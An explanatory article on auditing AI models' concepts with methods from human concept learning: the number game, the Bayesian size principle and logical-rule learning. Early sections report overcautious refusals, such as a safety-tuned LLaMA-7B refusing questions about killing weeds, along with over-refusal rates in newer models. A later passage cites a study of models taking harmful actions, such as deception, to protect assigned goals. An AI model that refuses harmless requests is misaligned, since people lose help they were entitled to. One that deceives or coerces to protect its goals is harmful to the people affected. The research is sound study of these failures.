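# Using experiments on human concept learning to audit the concepts of AI models

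## What a concept is, and how one might be tested in a model

Concept learning is the branch of psychology that studies how people learn to sort things into kinds, such as birds, furniture or lies, and how they decide whether something new belongs. In a typical experiment, a psychologist shows a person a few examples and asks which other things go with them, or asks how good an example of a bird a penguin is. Researchers now run similar experiments on AI models, chiefly language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text. They do this partly for safety. Developers train models to avoid harm and to be honest, and the training works as intended only if the model roughly agrees with the developers about what counts as harmful or honest.

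In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) further trained LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and up to 2,000 safety examples, most of which paired a harmful request with a refusal. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's replies much less harmful. With 2,000, however, the model also gave overcautious replies to more than half of a set of 50 harmless prompts, which included questions about killing weeds and where to shoot a photo. The model had learned some concept from its examples, but the examples fit more than one. "Requests that mention killing, shooting and the like" covers many of the same cases as "requests whose fulfilment would hurt someone". The two concepts differ on harmless requests like the one about weeds, and a training set built from harmful requests and everyday instructions is unlikely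 to contain many of those.

LLaMA-7B is an old model, and newer ones refuse far fewer such prompts, though they still often refuse harder ones. The six models in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, the collection from which Bianchi and colleagues took their 50. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to be harder. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that surface wording can still trigger a refusal when the request is clearly benign.

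Long before language models existed, W. V. O. Quine described how hard it is to tell what someone means by a word. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and the pointing fits all of these. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to AI and holds that people and models need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. One of its examples is an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The classifier and a person would both label a wolf in the snow "wolf", but the classifier's label would refer to the snow.

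A *concept* is whatever in a person or model sorts cases into members and non-members and guides inferences about new cases. A *category* is a group of things in the world, such as birds. The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases it applies to. If a child's concept of a bird also applies to bats, its extension is larger than the category of birds. This definition of a concept leaves open what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that different philosophers have identified concepts with mental representations, abilities or abstract objects, and that cognitive scientists mostly assume they are mental representations.

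The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes what a concept refers to from how a thinker applies it. For example, a person who wrongly believes that arthritis occurs in muscles can still be thinking about arthritis. An experiment on a model shows only how the model applies a concept, so for testing purposes, the extension of a model's concept is the set of cases that the model treats as members.

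### Four views of concepts

On the classical view, a concept is a definition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes this definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary (every member meets each one) and jointly sufficient (anything that meets them all is a member). The standard example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. The view is appealing partly because the same few conditions would explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But philosophers have found very few definitions that survive counterexamples. Knowledge was thought to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. The view also doesn't explain why people recognize an apple as a fruit faster than they recognize a plum as one, when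 both meet the definition equally well.

The prototype view replaces the definition with a summary of what members are usually like. Birds typically fly and have feathers, and a new case counts as a bird if it shares enough of the typical properties. Eleanor Rosch developed the idea in the 1970s from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the things a word covers often share only a family resemblance. On this view a penguin is a bird, but a poor example of one, and people's ratings of how good an example each member is (its typicality) strongly support the theory. The theory explains considered judgments less well. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog, though it now looks more like the typical raccoon. The theory also has trouble with combined concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people associate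 pet fish with bright colours, which are typical of neither pets nor fish.

On the exemplar view, the learner remembers particular cases and compares each new thing with them. A person who remembers one metal spoon and one wooden spoon can recognize either kind, whereas an average of the two would not look much like any real spoon. A single odd memory can also matter. Someone who has seen an ostrich should find it easier to accept an emu as a bird. If a model worked this way, one strange training example could determine how it handled the requests most similar to it. Psychologists argued for years over whether people use prototypes, exemplars or small theories about what makes something belong to a category. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the field came to accept that people use all three, on different occasions and even for the same subject.

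The Bayesian view treats concept learning as inference from evidence. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, starts from a *hypothesis space*, the set of candidate concepts that the learner considers, and represents each candidate by its possible extension. Every hypothesis *h* has a *prior* probability before the learner sees any examples and a *posterior* probability, p(*h* | *X*), after the learner has seen the examples *X*. The probability that a new case *y* belongs to the concept *C* is then the total posterior probability of the hypotheses that contain it:

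p(*y* ∈ *C* | *X*) = Σ p(*h* | *X*), summed over every *h* that contains *y*.

Suppose a learner has seen a set of refusals and now assigns probability 0.7 to the hypothesis "requests that would hurt someone" and 0.3 to "requests with violent words". The question about killing weeds fits only the second hypothesis, so the learner counts it as harmful with probability 0.3. A request for help emptying a grandmother's bank account fits only the first, so the probability is 0.7. A request for help shooting a neighbour fits both, so the probability is 1.

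The learner appears to follow a rule when one hypothesis holds nearly all the probability. If many overlapping hypotheses share the probability, acceptance fades gradually as cases become less like the examples, much as a similarity theory would predict. How quickly the probability concentrates depends partly on the *size principle*, by which hypotheses that cover fewer cases become more probable relative to broader ones as fitting examples accumulate. Tenenbaum's account describes which inference people make and leaves open how the brain carries it out, so it competes less directly with prototype and exemplar theories than they do with each other. Poth (2022), in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation*, similarly argues that Bayesian explanations complement explanations from similarity rather than replace them.

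### What a researcher can measure

A model's answers are the easiest evidence to collect. A researcher can ask whether a penguin is a bird, ask for a typicality rating from 1 to 7, or make a harmful request and observe the response. A model's answers to questions about a concept may not match its behaviour on tasks that depend on that concept. Bianchi and colleagues turned hateful instructions into questions that began "Do you think that", and found that even the model without safety training answered the questions safely. The same model still produced unsafe text when told to write an argument for the same claims.

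Token probabilities give finer detail than written answers. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Two models might both answer "yes" when asked whether an olive is a fruit, one with a probability of 0.55 and the other with 0.99. These probabilities suggest that the olive is near the edge of the first model's concept of fruit and well inside the second's.

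Researchers who have access to a model's internals can also record its *activations*. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes inside one layer for a given input. To compare two such lists, researchers commonly treat them as arrows and measure the angle between them. The cosine of that angle is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and |*a*| is the length of the arrow. *Cosine distance* is one minus this number. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite ones, and the lengths of the arrows make no difference.

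Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the activation for the word "bird" is (1, 0) and four kinds of bird have the invented activations below. For the robin, *a* · *b* is 4 and the lengths are 5 and 1, so the cosine is 4 / (5 × 1) = 0.8 and the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

| Item | Activation | Cosine distance from "bird" | Rank by closeness in the model | Rank by typicality among people |
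|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (4, 3) | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Owl | (12, 5) | 0.08 | 1 | 2 |
| Duck | (3, 4) | 0.40 | 3 | 3 |
| Penguin | (5, 12) | 0.62 | 4 | 4 |

The *Spearman correlation*, written ρ, measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. When there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. Here the robin and the owl each differ by one place and the others agree, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Four of the 24 possible orders of four items would score at least 0.8, so a random order would do so one time in six, and a serious test needs many more items. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used 1,049 items in 34 categories. For more than 40 models, it compared each item's cosine similarity to its category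 name with human ratings of how typical the item is. It found that the models matched people better on which items belong together than on which are typical.

Geometry of this kind is indirect evidence. Rane and colleagues caution that a human-like arrangement of activations does not guarantee that the model uses the concepts in a human-like way. A model may also represent a distinction internally but fail to act on it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) attributes safety failures in languages with little training data to this problem. Its method computes directions that mark harmfulness from the mean activations of harmful and harmless prompts in better-supported languages, then uses them to classify prompts in other languages. In all three models, these directions classified prompts better than random directions did whenever the classifier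 had at least a few examples from the target language.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, comes closest to a psychologist's learning experiment. The researcher picks the examples, trains the model and looks at what changes on cases outside the set. Before fine-tuning models on demonstrations, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained them on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed. In Bayesian terms, the documents gave the models different priors. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likewise found that demonstrations of good behaviour are often not enough on their own, and that teaching a model the reasons for the behaviour can work better.

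### Three questions for an audit

A *concept audit* tests whether a model's concept covers the cases and supports the inferences that its developers or users intend. The same measurements can be used to test whether the concept matches the human one, or whether anyone can predict how it will extend to new cases. The comparison with humans is the easiest to run because psychologists have decades of data on people, but it shows whether the model has the intended concept only when the developers want the ordinary human one.

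At least one developer wants its model to hold a stricter standard of honesty than many people do. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document that sets out the values the model should hold (Fortune, 2026). *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage from it that asks for standards of honesty well above those many people expect of one another. The passage gives the example of telling someone that you love a gift when you do not, a white lie that many people think is fine. Suppose that a model trained on this document classes the remark about the gift as a breach of honesty, while most people in a survey let it pass. The model would then match its developers' intentions but not most people's judgments. A researcher could not tell from either result what the model will do when a user wants help hiding a surprise party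 from a spouse.

Prediction can also succeed where both comparisons fail. A model that refused every request containing the word "kill" would have the wrong concept of harm by anyone's standard, but its refusals would be easy to predict. Real models are harder to predict. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) fits a regression to models' choices across pairings of 14 goals with 18 harms, using separately estimated numbers to describe each goal and harm. When one harm was left out of the fit, the regression still explained about 56% of the variation in the choices that involved it. Most of the variation it missed was specific to individual goals and harms rather than to broader categories such as deception or coercion, which safety training targets. An auditor who knows how a model treats deception in general may therefore still have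 to test the particular deceptive act.

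## The number game: generalizing from a few examples

In the number game, a computer program produces a few whole numbers between 1 and 100, and the player judges which other numbers it is likely to produce. Nobody tells the player the rule. If the program has produced only 60, the player has little reason to think 20 is more likely than 53. If it has produced 60, 80, 10 and 30, then 20 seems likely and 53 does not, because all the numbers are multiples of 10. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, the player will probably judge 53 likely and 20 unlikely. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) introduces the game with these three lists.

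Tenenbaum described the game in 1999, and it became a common teaching example for the Bayesian view of concepts. It is also convenient for trying out a concept audit, because it has only 100 possible cases. A researcher can ask about every case and record the whole extension of the player's concept, which nobody can do for a concept like harm.

### The Bayesian model

Tenenbaum's hypothesis space contains mathematical rules, such as "even numbers" or "powers of 2", and intervals, such as "numbers from 50 to 60". The intervals make generalization fade gradually with distance from the examples, as similarity theories predict. Every interval that contains 52, 55 and 57 also contains 53, but fewer of them contain numbers further away.

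There are 5,050 possible intervals between 1 and 100. Lake and colleagues' version of the model has 5,084 hypotheses, so only a few dozen are rules. If every hypothesis started with the same probability, the intervals would have almost all of it. The prior therefore sets how much probability goes to the rules as a group and how much goes to the intervals.

The model also needs a *likelihood*, which is the probability of seeing these examples if a given hypothesis were true. Suppose the program picks each number at random from the members of its concept and may pick the same one twice. If the hypothesis *h* has |*h*| members, each of them comes up with probability 1/|*h*|. For a list *X* of *n* numbers, the likelihood is then

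p(*X* | *h*) = 1 / |*h*|ⁿ if *h* contains every number in *X*, and 0 otherwise.

The learner multiplies the likelihood by the prior and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior p(*h* | *X*). The learner then sums over the hypotheses as before.

The size principle follows from the likelihood. There are 7 powers of 2 up to 100 (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and 50 even numbers. If the program produces 16, the likelihood is 1/7 under "powers of 2" and 1/50 under "even numbers", so the example favours powers of 2 by 50/7, or about 7 to 1. If it produces 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1. All four numbers are even, but a program choosing at random among the 50 even numbers would be unlikely to produce a power of 2 four times in a row. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) calls a run like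 this a suspicious coincidence.

A strong prior can outweigh the size principle for the first few examples. Suppose the learner initially thinks that "even numbers" is 100 times as probable as "powers of 2". After one example, "even numbers" is still 14 times as probable, and after two it is about twice as probable. After three examples, "powers of 2" is almost 4 times as probable as "even numbers".

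### Strong and weak sampling

The calculation above assumes *strong sampling*, in which the examples come from the concept itself. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks the examples without regard to the concept and then labels them. For example, a teacher might draw a number between 1 and 100 out of a hat and say whether it belongs to the concept. The chance of drawing 16 is 1/100 whatever the concept is, and 16 belongs to both "powers of 2" and "even numbers", so the likelihood ratio is 1. It stays 1 however many such examples the teacher draws. Only a number that belongs to one concept but not the other can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the teacher draws 6 and says no, that rules out "even numbers".

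A small calculation shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose a learner considers only four hypotheses: powers of 2, numbers from 10 to 20, even numbers, and all numbers from 1 to 100. Each has a prior of one quarter. The table gives the probability the learner should assign to each of four new numbers.

| New number | Strong sampling, after 16 | Strong sampling, after 16, 8, 2, 64 | Weak sampling, after 16 | Weak sampling, after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
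|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.66 | over 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.46 | under 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 24 | 0.11 | under 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 87 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Four examples narrow the concept to the powers of 2 under strong sampling. Under weak sampling, the same examples rule out only the interval from 10 to 20, and the learner becomes more willing to accept 24 and 87.

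Each assumption is reasonable in some settings. Lake and colleagues use the first for the number game. They use a likelihood that depends only on the labels, and a prior that favours shorter formulas, for experiments in which people work out a logical rule from labelled shapes.

### How people play

Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published a large set of human answers to the number game in 2016, and most later work on the game uses it. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, 606 participants saw lists of one to four numbers and answered yes or no to whether other numbers belonged with them. There were 255 lists, each paired with every number from 1 to 100, and about 12 people judged each pairing. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) report in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* that the lists came from 79 concepts. Some were as simple as the primes, and others applied functions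 such as 2ⁿ + 1, which few players would guess.

People's answers roughly follow the Bayesian model. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Kevin Ellis writes that people who have seen 16, 8, 2 and 64 are almost certain that the other powers of 2 belong, and think odd numbers like 23 are extremely unlikely to. But they still consider 24 plausible, whereas the four-hypothesis learner in the table gives it a probability of 0.0004. People seem to keep the broader rule in mind for longer than the size principle predicts.

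Lake and colleagues found the same thing when they compared Tenenbaum's model with people on 51 of the lists. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the proportion of people who said yes was 0.66. For the list 66 and 78, the model gave "multiples of 6" a posterior probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The size principle implies roughly this ratio, since there are 50 even numbers and 16 multiples of 6 up to 100, and (50/16)² is about 10. People mostly missed the multiples of 6 or found them less convincing, and their answers fitted "even numbers" better. After 8, 80 and 48, the model gave "multiples of 8" a probability of 0.89, but people also accepted other even numbers, numbers ending in 8, and all the numbers in the eighties.

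Lake and colleagues tested whether the prior was wrong and people consider even numbers much more probable at the outset. They fitted a separate prior probability for each of the 5,084 hypotheses, using the answers to 178 other lists, but the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also let the likelihood of each hypothesis take any shape, so most of the improvement came from changing how the examples count as evidence. However, that second model had more than half a million adjustable numbers and could in effect change the hypotheses, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the size principle.

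### Do language models narrow their concepts?

Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five language models for the size principle: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. All five date from 2024 or earlier. Each model read a list of numbers, such as 64 and 96, and answered yes or no to whether the program would also produce another number, such as 49. The researchers considered 33 mathematical rules and no intervals, and kept the 146 lists that fitted at least two rules.

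They also built a version with cities. Frankfurt and Marseille, for example, are both in Europe and in the northern hemisphere. Of the 500 prominent cities in the researchers' pool, 116 are European and 449 are northern, so the two examples should favour Europe over the northern hemisphere by (449/116)², or about 15 to 1. This version has 181 lists of cities and 18 hypotheses about them. Nobody has collected human answers for it, so the only available comparison is with the Bayesian model.

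To find out which rule a model was following, the researchers compared its yes and no answers with the members of each rule that fitted the list. They used the F1 score,

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of members the model accepted, *FP* the number of non-members it accepted and *FN* the number of members it rejected. A perfect match scores 1. A model that said yes to every number from 1 to 100 would score 0.13 against the powers of 2 and 0.67 against the even numbers, and would therefore appear to follow the broader rule.

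Something similar happened when the researchers asked the models directly. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the number questions, whereas people answered yes to 24%. Most models matched the smallest rule no better than a baseline that always said yes or answered at random, and longer lists mostly didn't help. GPT-4o improved slightly once it had three or four examples. We can learn little about the size principle from the weaker models' results, because a model that tends to answer yes would fail the test whatever concept it had formed. Psychologists call this kind of mismatch a gap between competence and performance.

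Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure either, at least for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked the models directly about the properties of numbers, such as whether 2 is even, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.98, while Mistral-7B had 0.38. On cities, even the weakest models scored 0.81, but they still showed no effect when asked the direct question.

The results changed when the prompt supplied the hypotheses. One prompt listed the properties of every example and of the number in question, such as that 64 is even, a square and divisible by 8. GPT-4o then preferred the smallest rule more strongly as the number of examples grew, and its answers closely matched people's. A prompt with two worked answers, each of which named a rule before deciding, had a similar effect on GPT-4o. The other models were less consistent. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved a good deal on cities and less on numbers,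 and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that language models can favour specific hypotheses when they are explicitly given the possible hypotheses. But a simpler strategy would produce many of the same answers. The numbers 64 and 96 share three of the properties in the prompt: both are even, divisible by 4 and divisible by 8. A model that accepted only numbers with all three properties would accept exactly the multiples of 8. It would arrive at the smallest rule without comparing how many numbers fit each rule.

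Other lists could separate the two strategies. For example, 15 and 75 are both odd, end in 5, and are divisible by 3 and by 5. A model that requires every shared property would reject 25, which isn't divisible by 3. A Bayesian learner with equal priors on these four rules would accept 25 with probability 0.93, because "ends in 5" includes 25 and covers the fewest numbers of the four.

### Fitting a prior to a model's answers

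To estimate the prior, Bazigaran and Sohn gave all 255 lists to o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and asked about every number from 1 to 100 ten times. They then fitted a Bayesian model with two adjustable numbers separately to its answers and to people's. The *rule bias* is the share of prior probability that goes to rules, with the rest going to intervals. The *lapse rate* allows for examples and answers that don't follow the concept. For people, the best fit had a rule bias of 0.9 and a lapse rate of 0.15. For o1-mini, the rule bias was 1 and the lapse rate 0, which means the fitted model gives intervals no probability, however closely the examples cluster.

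Bazigaran and Sohn also changed parts of the Bayesian model to see which parts mattered. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each version's predictions were from the actual answers. It runs from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns with no overlap.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, rule bias 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
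| Rule bias and lapse rate fitted to the answers | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, ignoring the prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Surprisingly, the model predicts people's answers slightly better without the size principle (a divergence of 0.33) than with it (0.36). The fitted version, which keeps the principle, does better than both, at 0.30. But Bazigaran and Sohn don't report a fitted version without the principle, so these figures don't show which would predict better if both were fitted. Averaging over hypotheses matters much more than the size principle for predicting people, since the divergence rises to 0.60 without it.

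People do take the size of a hypothesis into account. Padmanabhan and colleagues analysed the same human data and found that people strongly preferred the smallest rule as the lists grew longer, though less strongly than the Bayesian model did. Both findings make sense if people treat each example as weaker evidence than the size principle assumes. If every example counted for half as much, 16, 8, 2 and 64 would favour powers of 2 over even numbers by 51 to 1 instead of 2,600 to 1.

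A discount is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Lake and colleagues tried a related change by adding a parameter that tempers the whole posterior, and it made little difference to their results. Better theories seem possible. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and test theories of how people play the game. The agents' models predicted people's behavior better than the leading models from the literature.

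People's answers differ from the Bayesian model's, so an auditor who treats the size principle as the human standard may mark an AI model down for a departure that people share. It is safer to compare the AI model's answers directly with people's, and to use the Bayesian model to describe the differences.

o1-mini differed most from people when the list contained a single number. People who saw only 43 accepted some nearby numbers and some that fitted a rule, while o1-mini accepted little besides 43. With more examples, its answers came closer to the Bayesian model's predictions, and with four they were about as close as people's were.

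Bazigaran and Sohn attribute this to a strategy of choosing the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. After a single example, that hypothesis is always the interval that contains only the example. This interval has one member, so its likelihood is 1, which no other hypothesis can match. This helps explain why the last row of the table fits o1-mini best. It is also hard to reconcile with the fitted rule bias of 1, since a learner that considers only rules can't choose an interval. The two estimates describe different parts of the model's behaviour, since it follows rules when it has several examples and hardly generalizes when it has one. The fit was also fairly poor, at 0.49, so the rule bias is only a rough summary.

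o1-mini may instead have averaged over hypotheses but answered yes only when it was nearly sure, which would also lead it to accept 43 and reject almost everything else. The probability that the model assigned to "yes" might help tell the two explanations apart. Ellis measured that probability for GPT-4 in an earlier study of the game.

Newer models still seem to generalize mainly by rules, though the published evidence is thin. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and ran them on 50 models, the latest from April 2026. In the one example it gives from the number game, only 2 of 11 people who had seen 15, 39 and 35 said the program was likely to produce 41. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 answered yes in all ten of their runs, and their explanations were that 41 is odd, like the earlier numbers.

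People may have had an interval in mind, such as 15 to 39, which ends just before 41. That interval contains 25 numbers, half as many as there are odd numbers, so three examples favour it over the odd numbers by 8 to 1 before the prior is taken into account. Wu and colleagues picked this list because the models disagreed so sharply with people, so it doesn't show how often they disagree. The unanimous runs also overstate how sure the models were, because across the experiments, repeated runs of Claude Opus varied only about a tenth as much as people did, and those of Gemini 3.1 Pro about two fifths as much.

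### What a fitted prior tells an auditor

A fitted prior predicts which rule a model will choose when new examples fit more than one, whereas a list of the model's past answers covers only the cases that someone has tried. If a model has a rule bias of 1, an auditor can expect it to generalize from 15, 39 and 35 to every odd number, including 97, without having tested it on those examples. People's rule bias of 0.9 gives some weight to "numbers in the teens and thirties", so the auditor also knows roughly where the model's answers will differ from its users'.

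An auditor could use the same approach to study concepts like harm, by showing a model a few requests that a policy forbids and asking which other requests the policy forbids. From the answers to many such sets, the auditor could estimate how much prior probability the model gives to "requests that would hurt someone" and how much to "requests with violent words". The estimate would help predict how the model will interpret a policy its developers haven't written yet.

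Developers would also want to know what the model assumes about sampling. Suppose they want it to refuse harmful requests in general, but all three of their examples are about weapons. If there are ten times as many harmful requests as requests about weapons, a learner that assumes strong sampling will favour "requests about weapons" by 1,000 to 1, leaving aside its prior, and could end up helping with a poisoning. The developers could correct this by including a few examples about poisons and fraud. A learner that assumes weak sampling would be as uncertain between the two concepts as it was before seeing the three examples.

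To apply the size principle, an auditor needs to know the size of each hypothesis. This is easy to find for the powers of 2 up to 100, but nobody can count all the requests that would hurt someone. For the city game, Padmanabhan and colleagues chose a fixed pool of 500 cities and counted the members of each hypothesis within it. An auditor could do the same with a pool of requests, but the sizes would then depend on the pool. The 500 cities are those that appear most often in web text, with some substitutions, and 178 of them are in North America and only 59 in Africa. In a pool chosen by population, "African cities" might be a much larger hypothesis.

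All of these experiments put the examples in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. A model that treats examples in a prompt as strong samples may not treat fine-tuning data the same way, so an auditor can't assume that a prior measured with prompts also applies during training.

Results can also depend on how the model's answers are obtained. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) gave GPT-4o a different inference task, in which random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. GPT-4o was right 9.0% of the time when it reasoned step by step before answering, and 21.4% of the time when the researchers took the answer from its next-token probabilities. The test used small samples and only one prompt, but it seems an auditor who fitted a prior to the written answers could get a different result from one who used the probabilities.

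### Does the model compute this way?

A good fit to the Bayesian model's answers doesn't show that a system works through the Bayesian calculation. Lake and colleagues generated 100,000 practice games from Tenenbaum's model and trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the answers. On 51 lists held out of training, the network's answers correlated with the Bayesian model's at 0.997. The network was never trained on posterior probabilities, and it produces each answer in one pass, without summing over the model's 5,084 hypotheses.

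The network's activations, however, grouped the lists by the kind of hypothesis that best explained them, such as powers, multiples or even numbers, although the training data contained no labels for these groups. So the network had developed something that resembled the hypotheses, even though it didn't carry out the sum. The researchers could see this only because they had access to the network's internals.

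People may not carry out the sum either. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) points out that infinitely many hypotheses could explain the same examples once a learner can consider any concept that words or code can express. No one could add them all up. The paper's cognitive model keeps only a small pool of hypotheses at a time, each consisting of a description in ordinary language and a Python program, and uses a language model to revise them as new examples come in.

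The usual reply is that the Bayesian model describes only a learner's conclusions, which is enough for an audit if it correctly predicts answers it wasn't fitted to. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested this by giving five language models numerical problems in which the variable names suggested one relation and some of the examples in the prompt contradicted it. With more contradicting examples, the language models' answers moved away from what the names suggested and towards the examples. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the answers with at most five contradicting examples, then used it to predict the answers with 8, 12, 16 and 20. The results for four of the five language models were consistent with Bayesian updating.

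This is a harder test than fitting a curve to answers already collected, but the predictions all concerned one kind of task, so they don't show that a prior measured on one subject will hold for another. Padmanabhan and colleagues found reason to doubt that it will, because the prompt that listed properties helped Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B much more with cities than with numbers. A system that really weighs hypotheses by their size should do so for any subject it knows well. It is harder to predict how a system will behave elsewhere if it has only learned to give similar answers on familiar material.

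Evidence about mechanisms could help to distinguish these possibilities. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* treats this problem as Bayesian inference. The evaluator starts with prior beliefs about how a model might compute its answers, then updates them on evidence from both its behaviour and its internals. How much an answer should change those beliefs depends on the demands of the task and on anything else that affects performance, such as Llama-3-8B's tendency to answer yes. An evaluator who overlooked this tendency would conclude that the model favours broad concepts, even though its answers may be almost no evidence of which concepts it has.

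## Learning logical rules from labelled examples

The number game uses only examples that belong to the concept, but another classic experiment also includes examples that don't. The learner sees a set of objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, and guesses which of them a made-up word such as "wudsy" describes. The experimenter then gives the right answers and shows another set. The hidden rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set".

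The experiment uses weak sampling, so the size principle can't help learners choose between two rules that fit all the labels. If learners still favour one, the preference comes from their prior.

### Easy and hard rules

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied rules about three features with two values each. Suppose an object is large or small, black or white, and a square or a circle. There are then eight possible objects, and every rule that picks out four of them has one of six logical forms. The easiest and the hardest look like this:

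- Easy: black.
- Hard: (large and ((white and square) or (black and circle))) or (small and ((white and circle) or (black and square))).

The hard rule covers objects that have none or exactly two of the features "large", "black" and "square". A learner has to check all three features to tell whether an object fits the rule.

Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) explained the order of difficulty by the length of the shortest formula for each rule. The formulas use only "and", "or" and "not", and a formula's length is the number of times it names a feature. The six forms have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty for Shepard's participants.

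Feldman then tested people on 41 logical forms, including some with four features, using drawings of amoebas. Participants saw all the members and non-members at once (for 20 seconds if there were four members) and then sorted them one at a time. They made more mistakes on rules with longer formulas. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, the two effects explained about half the variation in accuracy.

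The labelling effect helps explain why people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square". Both formulas name two features, but the first is true of one of the four combinations of colour and shape, and the second is true of three.

### A prior over formulas

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a mental language whose parts combine much as words do. A *probabilistic language of thought* assigns a probability to each way of combining the parts. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) uses this idea to extend the Bayesian view from a fixed list of hypotheses to every rule that a grammar can produce.

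A small grammar shows how the prior works. It generates a rule by picking a single feature with probability 0.6, joining two shorter rules with "and" with probability 0.2, or joining them with "or" with probability 0.2. It generates the shorter rules in the same way. If there are six equally likely features (blue, green, circle, square, large and small), the rule "blue" has a prior of 0.6 × 1/6, or 0.1. "Blue and circle" has a prior of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.002. Each extra feature makes a rule 50 times less probable. This follows from the grammar, so researchers don't have to set a prior for each rule separately.

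The model also allows for noise, because a learner may misremember a label or see a wrong one. Goodman and colleagues multiply a rule's probability by e^(−*b*) for every example the rule mislabels, where a larger *b* means less tolerance for errors. In the calculation below, each error divides the probability by 10.

Suppose the learner considers four rules and sees three objects: a blue circle that is wudsy, and a blue square and a green circle that are not. "Blue" misclassifies the blue square, so its weight is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. "Circle" misclassifies the green circle and has the same weight. "Blue and circle" makes no errors and keeps its weight of 0.002. "Blue or circle" makes two errors, and its weight falls to 0.00002. The weights add up to 0.02202, and dividing each weight by this total gives the rule's posterior probability. The last two columns show what happens if the learner sees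 the same kinds of object a second and a third time.

| Rule | Prior | Errors per round | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Circle | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Blue and circle | 0.002 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Blue or circle | 0.002 | 2 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

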